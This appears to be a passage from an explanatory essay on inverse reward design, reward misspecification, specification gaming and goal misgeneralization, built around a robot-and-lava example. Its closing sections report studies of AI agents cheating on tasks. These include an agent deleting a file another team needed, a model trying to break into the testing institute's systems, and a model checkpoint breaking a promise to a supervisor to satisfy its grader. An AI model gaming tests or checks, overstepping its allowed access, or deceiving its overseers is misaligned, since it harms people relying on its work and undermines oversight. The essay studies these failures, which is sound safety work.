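Trap visits fell by 93.6% compared with standard Q-learning. Another table in the paper gives much lower counts for the same grid size, a fall from 141 to 10, but a similar percentage decrease. Singha explains that the cautious agent's low average reward of 1.23 is intentional, because the other agents earned their rewards in the traps. But the goal alone is worth 10 points, so the low average suggests the cautious agent seldom reached it.

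A test on a smaller grid supports IRD's lesson that measuring uncertainty doesn't help unless the agent acts on it. An agent that measured both kinds of disagreement but didn't act on them visited traps 13.5 times, compared with 16.2 for ordinary Q-learning. With discounting, visits fell to about zero.

The annotators in these tests were simulated, and Singha programmed one of them to give erratic ratings specifically to the traps, so the warning was built into the places where the agent needed it. Without any annotators, the agent visited traps 4 times, so much of the avoidance came from disagreement among its own estimates. But the traps were present throughout training, and the agent could learn about them by visiting. Rob never encounters lava in training, and the method has no equivalent of IRD's reasoning about what the training environment left out.

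The formula's ranking of options also depends on where zero is. Disagreement increases the number a score is divided by, which brings a negative score closer to zero and makes a bad option look better. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score covers only positive values. Suppose Rob can take a dirt route worth −6, with no disagreement, or a lava route worth −10 on average, with enough disagreement to divide its score by 5. The lava route then scores −2, and Rob takes it. If the designer first adds 20 points to both routes, the dirt route scores 14 and the lava route scores 2, so Rob stays on the dirt. IRD's planner had a similar weakness before it was given a reference point.

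## What does the example show about specification gaming and distribution shift?

The lava story also works as an argument about reward functions in general, and the argument doesn't depend on IRD being the right remedy:

1. A designer can check a reward function in only a limited number of situations.
2. Many different reward functions produce the same behaviour in all of them.
3. As far as those checks go, the one the designer wrote is an arbitrary pick from this group.
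4. In new situations, the reward functions in the group favour different behaviour.
5. A capable agent finds whatever the written one favours and does it.

If all five steps hold, good behaviour in testing is weak evidence of good behaviour anywhere else.

### Checking the steps

Designers can hardly check every case in advance. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that specifying a system means, in principle, specifying the right action for every observation it could ever receive, and that people cannot even imagine truly strange situations. Still, a short rule can cover cases nobody listed. If Alice had penalised driving on anything hotter than 60 °C, her rule would have covered lava even if she had never thought of volcanoes. Her reward didn't cover lava because she tied it to a list of familiar terrains.

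The claim that many rewards agree in training applies to grass as well as lava, so it is stronger than the lava story suggests. In the first example, Rob could drive over 12 squares of dirt, or over 4 of dirt and 3 of grass. With dirt at −1 a square, Rob picks the all-dirt route whenever grass is worth less than about −2.7, so he takes the same route whether grass is worth −3 or −6. If Rob moves to a park where the dirt route is 20 squares long and the grass route is unchanged, the two values lead to different choices. With grass at −3, the grass route scores −13 and the dirt route −20, so Rob should take the grass. With grass at −6, the grass route scores −22, so he should stay on the dirt. The rewards can therefore disagree in a new park even when it contains only familiar terrain.

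The weakest step is calling the written reward arbitrary. That is fair for a zero that Alice left by default, but designers also write penalties for disasters they would never stage in a test, and IRD doesn't use the information in those numbers. Rob's general caution would keep it off lava that Alice had marked −100, but would also keep it away from an emergency exit that she had marked +100 and never tested.

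New situations must also make the difference between rewards count. Lava that lies off every good route changes nothing, however wrong its weight is.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents pursuing a fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than actions. In the model, the designer is in a position close to Alice's: the proxy reflects what the designer wants but carries no further information about the environment the agent will face. The agent then learns about that environment and exploits what it learns. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind does worse than one that acts with no knowledge, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example,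 a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid would rarely produce a code change that anyone accepted if it acted at random, let alone cause a disaster.

Lava is a poor illustration of this last point. Lava covers 5% of each Lavaland test map. If those squares were scattered independently, a robot that wandered over 20 different squares would touch lava about 64% of the time, so incompetence is dangerous there too. The example therefore shows that skill doesn't protect against a bad reward, but it doesn't show that skill creates the danger. Marklund and colleagues also point out that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. The five steps establish that behaviour can go wrong in new places, but they don't establish how badly.

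### Four failures that look alike

In the plain lava case, a change of surroundings exposes something the reward left out, and this leads to a side effect. If Rob survives the crossing, it does the job Alice gave it but causes harm along the way. In specification gaming, by contrast, the agent gets a high score without doing the job.

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case of specification gaming, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed their test with two disagreeing sensors to model this kind of gaming. They also mention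 a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so that it can collect it again.

The comparison is imperfect, because the boat learned to circle in the same game it trained on. The designers had expected points and progress to go together, but the boat's search for points led it to a part of the game where it could score without making progress. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in language models. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better answer. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features such as length can dominate the score. An agent's own search can therefore cause distribution shift, even if its environment stays the same.

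If the training environment includes the whole game, with the lagoon, then the proxy reward leads the agent to circle, and IRD infers that the designer probably wanted circling. The more competent the designer is assumed to be, the stronger this inference becomes. IRD can help only if the recorded training environment is limited to situations in which the designer saw the agent behave well.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues, includes a lava problem that looks almost identical to Alice's but has a different cause. The reward function already penalises lava, and the agent sees lava throughout training. In the test, the edge of the lava moves by one row, so an agent that has merely memorised a safe sequence of moves walks into it. The reward is correct, so IRD has nothing to reinterpret. The agent needs to check where the lava is as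 it moves, or keep a wide margin.

In goal misgeneralization, the reward is also correct, but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that learned to run to the right instead, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level in training. It also cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. The first two steps of the lava argument apply here too, since "collect the coin" and "run right" agree on every training level. The remedy doesn't carry over, because the coin agent acts from habits stored in a neural network and consults no written reward when it plays, whereas Rob plans from a reward function that Alice wrote and can ask what she meant by it.

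| Case | Reward | What is new | What goes wrong | Does IRD help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lava | Leaves out lava | Lava appears | Harm on the way to the target | Yes |
| Boat race | Counts points instead of winning | The agent finds a loop | High score, race unfinished | Only if the training environment lacked the loop |
| Gridworlds lava | Correct | The lava moves | The agent repeats a memorised route | No |
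| Coin | Correct | The coin moves | The agent runs right | No |

Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization as a synonym for reward hacking or a closely related term. But their definition of reward hacking requires a high proxy reward, which an agent that runs past the coin doesn't get. The distinction matters in practice because rewriting the reward could have fixed the boat's behavior but wouldn't fix the coin agent's.

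### Why something is always missing

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare reward functions to contracts and argue against blaming designers like Alice for carelessness. Economists have long accepted that contracts leave things out, because the parties cannot foresee every event, drafting is expensive, and courts cannot verify some of the things the parties care about. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will still walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because law and custom supply the missing term, whereas a robot receives only the written terms.

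This supports the first half of the lava argument because it treats gaps as a normal feature of instructions. It also suggests a different remedy from IRD's. Rob uses the environment where Alice wrote her reward to infer what the reward leaves out, while the worker uses general knowledge of what people expect.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a theorem about gaps in an agent's objective. In their model, a person always wants more of several attributes of the world, but these all draw on limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another. The agent's proxy covers only some of the attributes. If the agent improves its score until it can improve no further, it drives the omitted attributes to their lowest possible level.

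Suppose Alice has 10 units of effort to divide between speed and safety. Her true reward is ln(speed) + ln(safety), so each extra unit devoted to either adds less than the one before. Her proxy is ln(speed) alone.

| Speed | Safety | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

The proxy can never rise above 2.31, but the true reward has no lower limit. The last steps add almost nothing to the proxy and harm Alice the most. Her losses can grow without limit only because of this imbalance. If reducing safety past some point did no further harm, her losses would stop growing there.

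The lava example meets only some of these conditions. Alice's reward omits lava, but avoiding lava doesn't always compete with reaching the target, and on most maps a good dirt route may exist. The theorem's conclusion is harsher than the lava example's because the theorem assumes that everything the person values competes for the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid this outcome, such as letting the person revise the proxy as the agent works. Marklund and colleagues cite this work among the scenarios that might lead to catastrophe, and say it remains unclear whether such scenarios are easy to avoid.

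### Physics, reversibility and missing hypotheses

Filan's objection, that a robot that melts in lava is ignorant of physics rather than of Alice's wishes, applies to IRD as a remedy as well as to the lava example. A cautious IRD robot avoids lava because lava is new to it, even if it doesn't know that lava would melt it. That caution doesn't protect it from a danger that looks familiar. Suppose a thin crust of dirt covers the lava. Rob's sensors report dirt, and its training supports the weight it gives to dirt, so it drives on and falls through. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell separated information about how the world will unfold from information about how to value the possibilities. IRD deals only with the second kind.

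Other researchers try to prevent side effects without inferring anything about the designer. Victoria Krakovna's relative reachability measure, for example, penalises an agent for making states of the world impossible to get back to. Hadfield-Menell observed that an agent with such a penalty avoids lava if crossing it has the kind of consequences the measure penalises, but not if the objective merely failed to cover whether lava is good or bad. If Rob comes out of the lava hot but then cools down, a reversibility penalty may not discourage the crossing, whereas IRD would lead Rob around the lava. If Rob can drop into a dirt-floored pit and never climb out, the reversibility penalty applies, but IRD gives Rob no reason to avoid the pit because every square is familiar.

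For many side-effect examples, Hadfield-Menell imagines a simpler environment in which the harmful action wasn't possible, and assumes that the reward came from there. For example, a reward for moving a box works well in a room without a vase. On this reading, IRD defines a reasonable reward as one that works well in the environment where its designer developed it. Hadfield-Menell does not claim that every side effect fits this pattern.

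The problem is more serious when the true reward is not among those the agent considers, as with a robot that perceives terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. Irrelevant features do little lasting harm because evidence eventually rules them out, but Hadfield-Menell said that an agent with missing features can end up "confidently wrong". His example was Facebook, which can measure how much people engage with the site but has no feature for how much they regret it. Filan added that an agent can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the true hypothesis.

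According to Rohin Shah, Russell's answer to this is that an agent should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. It could start with simple hypotheses and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explain the evidence badly. Shah thinks this might work in principle, but doubts that it is computationally feasible or can handle preferences that change over time. The lava example raises another doubt, because Rob's training data contain no lava. A set of hypotheses that cannot express "lava is bad" therefore explains the data perfectly well, and nothing would prompt the agent to expand the set until it had already reached the lava.

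### Do current models misunderstand their instructions or disregard them?

Rob drives into lava because it lacks information about what Alice wants. A language model trained on text about volcanoes would have little need for IRD to avoid the lava if Alice asked it to plan Rob's route. Such models have much of the general knowledge that human workers use to fill gaps in a contract. If missing knowledge were the main cause of specification gaming, these models should rarely do it.

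Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rates at the high end, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, but not nearly wide enough to explain that spread. Differences in knowledge probably don't explain it either, since all these models have learned from vast amounts of human writing.

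The rates mix different failures. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This resembles the broken vase more than the circling boat. The agent may not have checked who needed the file, and it could not have found out by reading about human values.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks with explicit limits, which removes some of this ambiguity. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model the institute had tested for cheating tried it at least some of the time. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. In one incident, the institute accidentally set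 an impossible task, a situation that was unplanned, like the lava. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, and set off a security alert.

AISI found signs of both explanations. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, which AISI thinks may partly reflect genuine misunderstanding. In other cases, a model discussed in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them, and warns that a capable model's cheating could still do more damage.

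If models cheat only because they lack a clear statement of what people want, supplying one should stop the cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this on 22 models and 23 hacking tasks. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs. The rate fell to 8.5% with the strictest instruction, which listed the forbidden behaviours and included a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. The large drop fits the idea that models had misread what was allowed, but some may have responded to the threat of failure rather than to the information.

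To separate what the developer wants from what earns reward, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to choose between finishing the job and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

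A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, saved near the end of a training run, broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. A model that cared about its developer's wishes would have kept the promise more often when the leadership wanted honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the tendency to follow the grader over the leadership grew during training. This is good evidence that the model disregarded its developer's wishes, because the documents had told it what they were. But the training run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how often released models behave this way.

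IRD assumes an agent that is trying to earn the true reward but lacks information about it, so it does not address a case like this checkpoint, which had the information and followed the grader instead. Broader testing may not help much either. Alice could expose Rob's problem by putting lava in her training map and watching him drive into it. But a model that aims to please its grader will behave well in every training situation where the grader rewards good behaviour, and Højmark and colleagues warn that adding more such situations may not change its underlying aim.
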